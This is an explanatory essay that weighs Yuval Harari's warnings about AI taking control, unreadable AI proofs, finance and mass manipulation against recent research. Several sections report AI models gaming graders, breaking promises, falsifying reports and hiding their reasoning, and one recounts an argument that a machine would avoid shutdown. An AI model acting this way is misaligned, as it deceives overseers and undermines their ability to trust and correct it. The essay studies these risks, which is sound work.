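To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most cases. It did worst with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the model it was trained from already leaned that way.

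Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of its training, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets, and results were mixed in the other two. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed little from version to version.

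Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the job. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

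The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It lied by default and stopped when it believed honesty would earn a better mark. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an aim nobody intended. It doesn't show how common such aims are in products that people use, because companies add safety training before they release a model and most of the tests concerned programming. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 probably went through far more reinforcement learning, which might explain the difference, but nobody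 has tested this.

### How an aim can spread without a reward

An unintended aim doesn't have to earn rewards itself. It can spread because it tends to appear alongside something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the process with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads in a population. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

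Here *z* is 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance, Cov, is positive when answers with the trait tend to get more reinforcement.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 50 are good and 50 bad. Thirty of the good answers and ten of the bad ones flatter the user, or 40% in all. If training kept only the good answers, 60% of them would be flattering, although the grader never looked for flattery. The equation gives the same increase, since a covariance of 0.1 divided by an average of 0.5 is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. Real training takes many smaller steps in the same direction.

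In the paper's simulation, rewards depended only on the quality of an action. Traits associated with higher quality became more common, and those associated with lower quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful. Developers who know what to look for might therefore prevent some unwanted aims by making sure a model never shows them early in training.

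In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a more general account. They wanted to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause of a bad trait. Their framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

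For example, if a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task, it practices a trick that works on only one of them one time in a thousand, but it can practice working out what the grader will reward every time. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. This is a problem for developers, because varied training also makes models more capable and is a common remedy for narrow mistakes like the one with the coin.

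Other experiments have had mixed results. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four kinds of task with loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. Anthropic had found in 2025 that models that learn to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training system.

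Good traits can spread too. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that rewarded honesty, concern for human welfare and openness to correction, and found evidence that such training can make models behave better more broadly. But nobody can reliably predict whether training will improve or corrupt a model's behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments because, they write, the field lacks a principled understanding of how trained agents will behave in new settings.

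Harari's first premise therefore stands, with one qualification. Current AI systems make real decisions, and their goals can differ from what their makers intended, but none of these experiments found a model with the goal of ruling people. A model that only aims to score well on its current task is a much smaller threat than one with long-term plans. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such models generally share no common goal and that many would settle for very little, which makes them easier to guard against for now. Redwood Research expects them to pose an enormous risk of loss of control if they became vastly superhuman, so the threat depends heavily on Harari's second premise, the forecast of a very large gap in intelligence.

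### Has a less intelligent being ever controlled a more intelligent one?

In London, Harari said, "There is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one." He was more careful in Prague. In both Impuls and K-News, he speaks only of beings *much* more intelligent than those trying to control them. Control here means being able to correct, redirect or stop the other side, and by that definition the London version is false.

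Parasites are the clearest example of a less intelligent organism controlling a more intelligent one. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism with no brain, makes infected rats and mice less afraid of cats, which helps the parasite reach a cat's gut, where it reproduces. This ability evolved through selection among countless variants over a very long time, and it works because a rat cannot find out what is happening to it. Developers have a similar kind of control over an AI because they can alter its parameters directly, but a highly intelligent AI, unlike the rat, might understand exactly what they were doing.

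In *Sapiens*, Harari wrote that wheat had domesticated humans, who cleared fields, carried water and wore themselves out for its benefit. Wheat did thrive, but it could not have stopped farmers from switching to barley, so it did not control them in the sense that matters here.

Much the same is true of infants. A crying baby can get its parents out of bed at night, but it can't overrule their decision to vaccinate it. The parents do what the baby needs because they care about it, as evolution and culture have led most parents to do, and the baby is in real trouble if they don't. This case suggests that people might live well alongside a superior intelligence without controlling it, a possibility Harari's argument leaves out. But they would have to trust its motives completely.

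Voters control experts, up to a point. Few voters could run a central bank or design a vaccine, but they can vote out a government, and the next one can replace its advisers or cut their budgets. This works partly because there are many experts and they often disagree in public, so an outsider can compare them. Experts are also people, so they need salaries and can go to prison. And the gap between experts and voters is small enough that an honest expert can explain the main points to a patient listener.

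Company owners have had more trouble keeping control. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that shareholders in large American companies had lost much of their control to managers, who knew the business better. Owners now use auditors, courts and the threat of dismissal to control managers. They also tie pay to results, and some managers respond by improving the reported figures rather than the company. Højmark and colleagues found very similar behavior in the AI model o3.

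So the weaker side can keep control when it has reliable institutions and can set clever parties against one another. People could try this with AI by having several systems check one another's work. But copies of one model may share the same faults, and so may models from rival companies, which train them in similar ways. Institutions also depend on judges and auditors being able to follow the evidence, which becomes harder as the gap in intelligence grows.

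Harari's third premise holds only in the form he gave it in Prague. There is no known case of a less intelligent side controlling a far more intelligent one in everything it does. That is a reason for caution, but it is weak evidence about what will happen, because there are very few cases of such a gap in intelligence, and in none of them did the less intelligent side build the more intelligent one.

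### Chickens did not design people

The last point is the main weakness in the comparison. Chickens had no control over how humans developed, but AI companies choose what every model learns and test it before release. They can also run a model thousands of times in simulated situations, look inside it for signs of what it is doing, and decide not to release it.

Russell anticipates part of this objection in his version of the analogy, in which the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the line that led to humans. Evolution offers a closer parallel. It shaped people by rewarding reproduction for millions of years, yet people invented contraception. The parallel isn't exact, because AI companies have some foresight and evolution had none. But both shape a mind by rewarding its behaviour, so the mind can end up wanting something other than what was rewarded.

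Højmark's results support the same reply with evidence instead of analogy. OpenAI designed o3's training and its researchers could examine the model at every stage, yet a late version broke most of its promises. Testing might not have revealed the problem, because the model would have kept its word more than nine times out of ten in a test that it believed rewarded honesty. People have a great advantage over chickens because they design the system they want to control, but they have yet to learn how to use that advantage well.

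In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sets out four steps developers need to take to keep an AI from taking power. First, they make sure that it follows instructions in situations where it could not cause a disaster even if it tried. Second, they establish that it isn't merely pretending. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over from one setting to another, until they can be confident that it will still follow instructions when it has a real chance to take power. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out doing so.

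The third step is the hardest because nobody can safely test the situation that matters most, in which people can no longer stop an AI. An AI's good behaviour while people can stop it doesn't show how it will behave then. A rough understanding of how training shapes behaviour, which van der Weij and colleagues are trying to develop, might eventually make that step less risky. As of December 2026, their work is still at an early stage.

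### Who expects people to stay in control, and why

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, also reject the idea that human and artificial minds sit on a single scale of intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that power, the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people get most of theirs from technology and institutions. A person with modern tools is already far more powerful than one without them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, much as factory workers moved from lifting things to running machines. They also expect companies to avoid systems they can't control, because such systems are bad for business.

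Harari agrees with them about power more than his comparison with chickens suggests. In the Economist interview, according to InternetUA, he stressed that AI's superior intelligence would not be decisive in itself, and that what mattered was whether people would let it turn into political and social control. He disagrees with them about what companies will do. In the K-News summary, he argues that competition will force banks and governments to hand over more decisions, because a digital banker can retrieve every transaction the bank has made and never takes a holiday.

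People can lose control this way even if the AI has no unintended aims. Each bank may be free to switch its system off, but it will lose money if its rivals keep theirs on. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about businesses where mistakes show quickly and are expensive, such as aviation. Their argument is weaker for AI companies, which compete on speed and have let their own models lead a fast-growing share of research.

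Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans compete for power because evolution gave them a drive to survive and reproduce, and that engineers do not have to build such drives into machines. He has since proposed systems with objectives and guardrails built into their design.

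His point counts against the idea that a clever machine must be ambitious, which Harari's chicken example encourages. But Russell has pointed out that a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct, since it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. LeCun's proposal also assumes that engineers can choose a system's objectives precisely, which they can't do with today's language models.

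Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants to limit the systems themselves. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he called for very capable AI that always serves people, often within a particular field such as medicine, and rejected unbounded systems with a high degree of autonomy. He and Harari discussed AI again in November 2026 in *On the Eve of Abundance*, published in Microsoft's magazine The Humanist Review. The magazine presented their subject as a future of vastly greater intelligence, which might help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend.

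Suleyman's position is closer to Harari's than his job would suggest. Harari told Ressa that he wanted to halt only the race to superintelligence, not AI as a whole, which can do much good in medicine, transport and schools. Both would accept powerful AI that stays a tool, but Suleyman thinks a company can build superintelligence that stays one, while Harari thinks this is impossible. Commercial demand works against Suleyman's approach, because customers pay for agents that finish long tasks without asking permission, and every such task gives the system more to decide.

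Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts most of Harari's argument but bases a possible solution on an exception to it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that a baby and its mother were the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He proposed building AI with something like a mother's instincts, so that it would want people to flourish even after it became more intelligent than them.

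By the stricter definition, a baby doesn't control its mother, so Hinton is proposing a safe way to give up control. That may be the most realistic hope if superintelligence arrives. But the decision couldn't be reversed, so people would have to get the AI's motives right while they could still correct them. The experiments on reward-seeking show how easily training can produce a system that behaves kindly in order to earn reward.

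The inventor Ray Kurzweil would avoid a contest between humans and AI by merging them. In *Osamostatní se AI nebo dojde k jejímu splynutí s lidskou inteligencí?*, a review of the Czech edition of Kurzweil's latest book, Pehe (2026) explains that Kurzweil once expected the merger to start in the 2040s and now thinks it may begin in the late 2030s. Harari thinks AI will probably have overtaken people before then, so people would still need to keep control of it in the meantime. Pehe also notes that Kurzweil says little about how such a merger would affect politics and society.

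### How likely is a takeover?

Harari's "therefore" is too strong, because his premises make it only probable, or perhaps only possible, that people will lose control of AI. They may well lose control if AI becomes far more intelligent than people and its makers still can't reliably choose its aims. But progress could slow, or alignment research could succeed. How worried to be depends on how likely the loss of control is.

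Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, is more worried than most. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without saying when. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report, *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). Hinton told the same audience that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control.

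Three years would end in late 2029, well before Harari's 2036. Christiano also has different reasons for concern. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His argument doesn't rely on an analogy with chickens, and each stage of it can be tested as companies train new models. But "high" is vague, because for a disaster of this size it could mean one chance in ten to some people and more likely than not to others.

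## What happens if people can no longer understand what AI does?

Harari also warns that people may hand over decisions because AI decides better than they do, until nobody can follow its reasons well enough to object. Mathematical results from autumn 2026 partly support him. AI has produced a proof that no person has read through, but people understood several of its other proofs well enough to improve them, and computers can check even the unread one. Computers can't check a decision to close a factory or refuse a loan in the same way, so the danger is greater in finance than in mathematics.

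### The farm and the bond yield

In the talk that K-News summarises, Harari imagined a chicken trying to work out why its whole farm is going to slaughter. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has reached 5.3% and the farming company has gone bankrupt. This yield is the return investors get for lending to the US government, and it influences the rates other lenders charge. If a company's rate rises by one percentage point when it renews $100 million of loans, it pays an extra $1 million a year, which can ruin a weak business. Nobody could explain this to a chicken, and Harari said that within ten years an AI might close businesses, put people out of work, and tell anyone who asked that the explanation was beyond the human brain.

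He gave Minton Beddoes a political version of the story, according to 数智奔流. Markets are crashing, and advisers tell a president or prime minister that they don't know why. The AI recommends a plan, and they don't know the reason for that either. The leader is free to refuse, but would then face the crash with no plan.

Unlike chickens, people have language, writing and mathematics, so they can break a long explanation into parts and share the parts out. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argued that this lets people understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. If he is right, no AI's reasons would be beyond the human brain, but they might take 300 years to read, which would be too long for a president in a crisis. Whether people can use AI's explanations therefore depends largely on how long they are and whether anyone can shorten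 them.

### Can people follow AI's proofs?

According to K-News, Harari said that scientists already see algorithms produce mathematical proofs that people cannot decipher. He argued that because physics, genetics and the financial system all rest on mathematics, a completely new mathematics would mean a complete loss of control. Harari spoke after OpenAI announced in early September that 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has accepted that the problem is solved, according to Český rozhlas' *Kdo bude v době AI objevitel* (2026), though the credit is disputed.

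"Understanding" a proof can mean checking that it is correct, following its steps, or grasping the idea that makes it work. A student may check every line and still not see why the theorem is true, while an expert who knows the idea may skip most of the lines. Computers can now check a proof if mathematicians write it in a language called Lean, in enough detail for a program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones.

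With some AI proofs, people have managed all of this. The *3SUM* problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and *all-pairs shortest paths* asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed had to grow roughly as *n*² for a list of *n* numbers and as *n*³ for a network of *n* points. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical saving is tiny, since even for a billion numbers *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% below *n*². But researchers had based many other results on the belief that no such saving was possible. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams explained that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened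 it, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song did similar work in November on a fast method for finding a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points in a network. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. People have also gone further than AI. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported.

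The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify. The conjecture implies, on the usual assumptions, that no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods on many optimisation problems. OpenAI released the AI's proof on 6 October with a version for Lean to check. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. She could evidently identify the new idea, but learning why such a construction works and what else it can do takes longer.

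The best example of what Harari warned about appeared after he had left Prague. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to any point stays very close to the value given by a known formula. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Alpöge released no version in ordinary mathematical language. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of such a version at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary.

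Mathematicians checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a day, although checking a major proof usually takes months, as Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the Riemann hypothesis itself and not a similar-looking statement, and they ran the proof through several checkers written by different programmers. One checker finished the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

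A clever enough AI might instead deceive the checker. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checking software during 2026, and some people feared that an agent would exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked. In response to the fear, he created a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's proof. Aaronson (2026) adds in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

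None of this explained why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." So by late November, Harari's claim about undecipherable proofs was literally correct.

People have since begun to decipher this proof. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude published a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it passed all his checks. He is also writing a guide in the style of classical number theory with help from three AI systems. Its second draft has 265 pages and still depends on thirteen statements that it does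 not prove. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson expects people will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

The proof was unreadable largely because of how Alpöge and Claude had written it, whereas nobody could fix the chicken's problem by rewriting the explanation. But Claude did part of the rewriting, and AI is helping with Rubinstein's guide, so people are relying on AI to explain AI. That is safe in mathematics because a program can confirm that the short and long proofs prove the same theorem.

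Well before today's AI, mathematicians also relied on computers for proofs too long to read. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way grocers stack oranges is the densest possible. The proof depended on huge computer calculations, and after years of work the referees were only 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project that used computers to check every step, which was completed in 2014.

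The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, so a text that nobody understands is not a proof. The hypothesis is true whatever one calls Alpöge's code, but they are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a statement is true. Understanding may also fall further behind. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that researchers have started to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by McBurnett, proposes that the profession give less credit for being first and more for what he calls "proof digestion".

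The weakest part of Harari's argument is the step from undecipherable proofs to a complete loss of control. People can understand and use a theorem without understanding its proof. Yates notes that mathematicians had already derived hundreds of results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis was true, and all of those now stand. New mathematics would threaten control if people acted on results they couldn't understand or check, which is much more likely in banking than in academic mathematics.

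### Will finance go first?

Harari expects finance to be one of the first fields in which people give up control completely, according to K-News. In the Economist interview, 数智奔流 reports, he described the history of finance as the invention of ever more complex ways for strangers to trust one another, from gold coins to bonds. Very few people understand the whole system even now. He expects AI to invent instruments that people can no more understand than a cow can understand shares, until perhaps nobody understands how finance works.

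Harari expects competition to push banks towards AI, and the same pressure can lead even careful banks to stop reviewing its decisions. Suppose a bank pays a loan officer $50 to review each loan that its AI approves. While the AI's mistakes cost an average of $100 a loan and the officer catches most of them, the review is worth the money. Once the AI improves and its mistakes cost only $20 a loan, the review costs more than it saves, and a rival that drops it can offer cheaper loans. The bank's calculation leaves out the risk that a model used by many banks fails at all of them at once, because other people would bear most of the cost.

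After a few years without reviews, the bank may also have no one left who can do them well. Budzyń and colleagues found a similar effect among doctors in Poland, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before their clinics introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Within months of its introduction, that rate fell to 22.4% in examinations they did without the AI. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

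Financial firms had handed few decisions entirely to AI by the time of the best available survey. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), and 75% were already using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. More worryingly, only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, mostly because they had bought it from another company. The survey predates the agents of 2026, so firms have probably delegated more since.

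In trading, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, listed the main dangers in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): many firms depend on a few suppliers, similar models may buy and sell at the same moment, cyberattacks are a threat, and some models are too opaque to test properly. The Bank of England said in April 2025 that a trading system might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause more of it, an unintended aim like those Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

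Harari may well be right that finance will be among the first fields where this happens, because its work is already digital and its results are easy to measure in money. But AI research has probably gone further, since Claude already leads a sizeable share of it at Anthropic and no regulator in that field requires a named person to approve each decision. British banks have to name senior managers who are personally responsible for each main part of the business, and supervisors expect independent staff to test the bank's models. These rules slow delegation to AI, though a manager who signs off a model without understanding it offers little protection.

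### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The clearest example of automated trading outrunning its supervisors involved much simpler programs than today's AI. The American market regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a simple rule:

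contracts to sell = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program sold 9,000 in the next. Volume usually rises when many people want to buy, so the rule seemed reasonable. But that afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Volume rose with few new buyers, so the program sold faster into a falling market. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

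The contract lost over 5% of its value in about four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause and the price began to recover. Trouble continued in individual shares. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades that evening.

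Nobody could have worked out the cause in five seconds. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors added to it by charging a London trader whose fake orders, they said, had helped push prices down. To stop the fall, the exchange needed only a symptom that a machine could recognise and the power to halt trading. Regulators later extended automatic pauses to individual shares, and European rules now require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

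Such safeguards work when harm quickly appears in a number that everyone can see, but bad lending can look profitable for years. According to the K-News summary, Harari said that during the last global crisis even the heads of institutions such as JP Morgan did not fully understand their complex credit instruments. That crisis supports his view that finance nobody understands is dangerous, but it also shows that people can create such finance without AI.

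### When is it safe to rely on something one doesn't understand?

People rely every day on things they do not understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully know how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Patients can trust the drugs because doctors have given them to enormous numbers of people, problems usually appear within minutes, and an anaesthetist stays in the room to deal with them. Passengers who cannot explain why an aeroplane flies also rely on a long safety record, and on engineers and inspectors who can explain it.

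Relying on a system becomes dangerous when the people who should understand it don't. Boeing installed software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and left the software out of the pilots' manual. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people before authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019. Aviation had the institutions that usually make it safe to trust a machine, but the people in them lacked the information they needed.

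By these standards, a bank can safely let an AI look for stolen credit cards, since customers soon report its mistakes and staff can reverse them. Harari's president is much worse off. There have been few major financial crises, so an AI adviser would have almost no record to judge. Nobody would see what would have happened under a different plan, and some of the plan's effects would be irreversible. A government that wanted to rely on AI in a crisis would have to test it for years beforehand on smaller decisions, and keep economists who could argue against it.

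The law can also require an explanation. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automatic credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Harari's AI, which tells people that they can't understand its reasons, would fail that test. But the right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false.

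### Can researchers read an AI's reasons directly?

An AI's account of its reasoning is not reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal processes estimated the rough answer, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. The model had probably learned the explanation from human text and the calculation by trial and error in training.

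Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can also leave out what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

*Interpretability* research tries to avoid this problem by examining the numbers inside a model as it works. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as a city or a lie, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This can reveal things that talking to the model does not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret aim, getting high scores from the system that graded it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three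 teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

The methods were still far from a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those captured just part of what the model was doing. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reported that a popular technique for finding concepts inside a model was worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests. An expert might need hours to trace the model's response to a few dozen words, while an agent that reviews a company's accounts may read hundreds of thousands of words. For now, a farmer who wanted to know why an AI had recommended closing the farm would do better to check the figures it used and ask another accountant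 than to rely on these methods.

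## Can AI manipulate people and win their affection on a mass scale?

AI can already change people's minds in a single conversation, and many users have grown attached to it. Harari's greater fear is that a company or government will combine the two by using an AI that people trust like a friend to tell them what to think. Hardly anyone has tested that combination. In the experiments so far, AI has persuaded people best when it argued openly with many facts, and hidden attempts to steer them have had much less effect.

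### Three claims and the worry about democracy

Harari said in Karlín that algorithms can "hack" people because they understand human emotions and weaknesses better than people themselves do, Impuls reported. A hacker uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner never wanted. In people, the flaws would be feelings such as fear, anger and vanity. A social media feed that learns what makes someone angry can keep them scrolling for an hour, and they will still feel that they chose to. Elections should record what voters want, so if somebody can change what voters want without their noticing, whoever has the better algorithm may win.

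Harari also argues that AI is mastering language, which holds societies together. According to Digital Watch, he called language humanity's superpower in Davos, because it let people persuade thousands and then millions of strangers to cooperate. He expects AI to take over everything made of words, including laws, contracts and scriptures. Žižek agrees that language is becoming an agent in its own right. This is a particular worry for democracies, because their citizens settle disputes by talking. In *Nexus*, Harari described democracy as a conversation, which may break down if millions of the participants are machines posing as people.

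Harari's newest claim is that AI could make intimacy possible on a mass scale. 数智奔流 reports that he told Minton Beddoes that relationships are the most powerful source of trust, but that no political or religious institution had ever been able to exploit them on a large scale. Stalin could make the whole Soviet Union listen to a speech on the radio, but he couldn't have a personal relationship with every listener. An organisation could now run millions of AIs that each befriend one person and then use that closeness to promote an opinion or a product. Harari thinks an AI companion that knows someone's history and moods could become the most persuasive communicator in the world.

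Harari often speaks of the biggest psychological experiment in history, but he has meant different things by it. In Davos he meant children who might interact mostly with AI from birth. In London, according to The Nerve, he meant the race to superintelligence. Ehl put a version of the phrase in the headline of his report from Forum 2000, but in the freely available part of the article he doesn't explain what Harari meant there. The phrase is best read as a general complaint that companies are changing how people live without knowing what will happen.

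### Do feeds steer people?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed what real users saw. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users around the 2020 American election. For three months, some saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other party did not change measurably.

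Nyhan and colleagues had a similar result with 23,377 Facebook users in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). Reducing the posts that some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on their political attitudes. Both teams worked with Meta, which owns the two platforms. Meta was also taking emergency measures against misinformation around that election, so its algorithm may have shown users less misinformation than usual.

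Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find shifts in political views. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration. People who switched away from the algorithmic feed did not move back.

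The researchers found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after they stopped using it. This may also help explain the earlier Facebook and Instagram results, because Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off for people who had used it for years.

Piccardi and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's help, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved them up or down the feed. Within ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more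 felt about two points colder. Americans' feelings about the other party had previously taken roughly three years to change by that much.

There is also direct evidence that feeds favour anger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose with those that users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed. The algorithm had learned what users reacted to, but they did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

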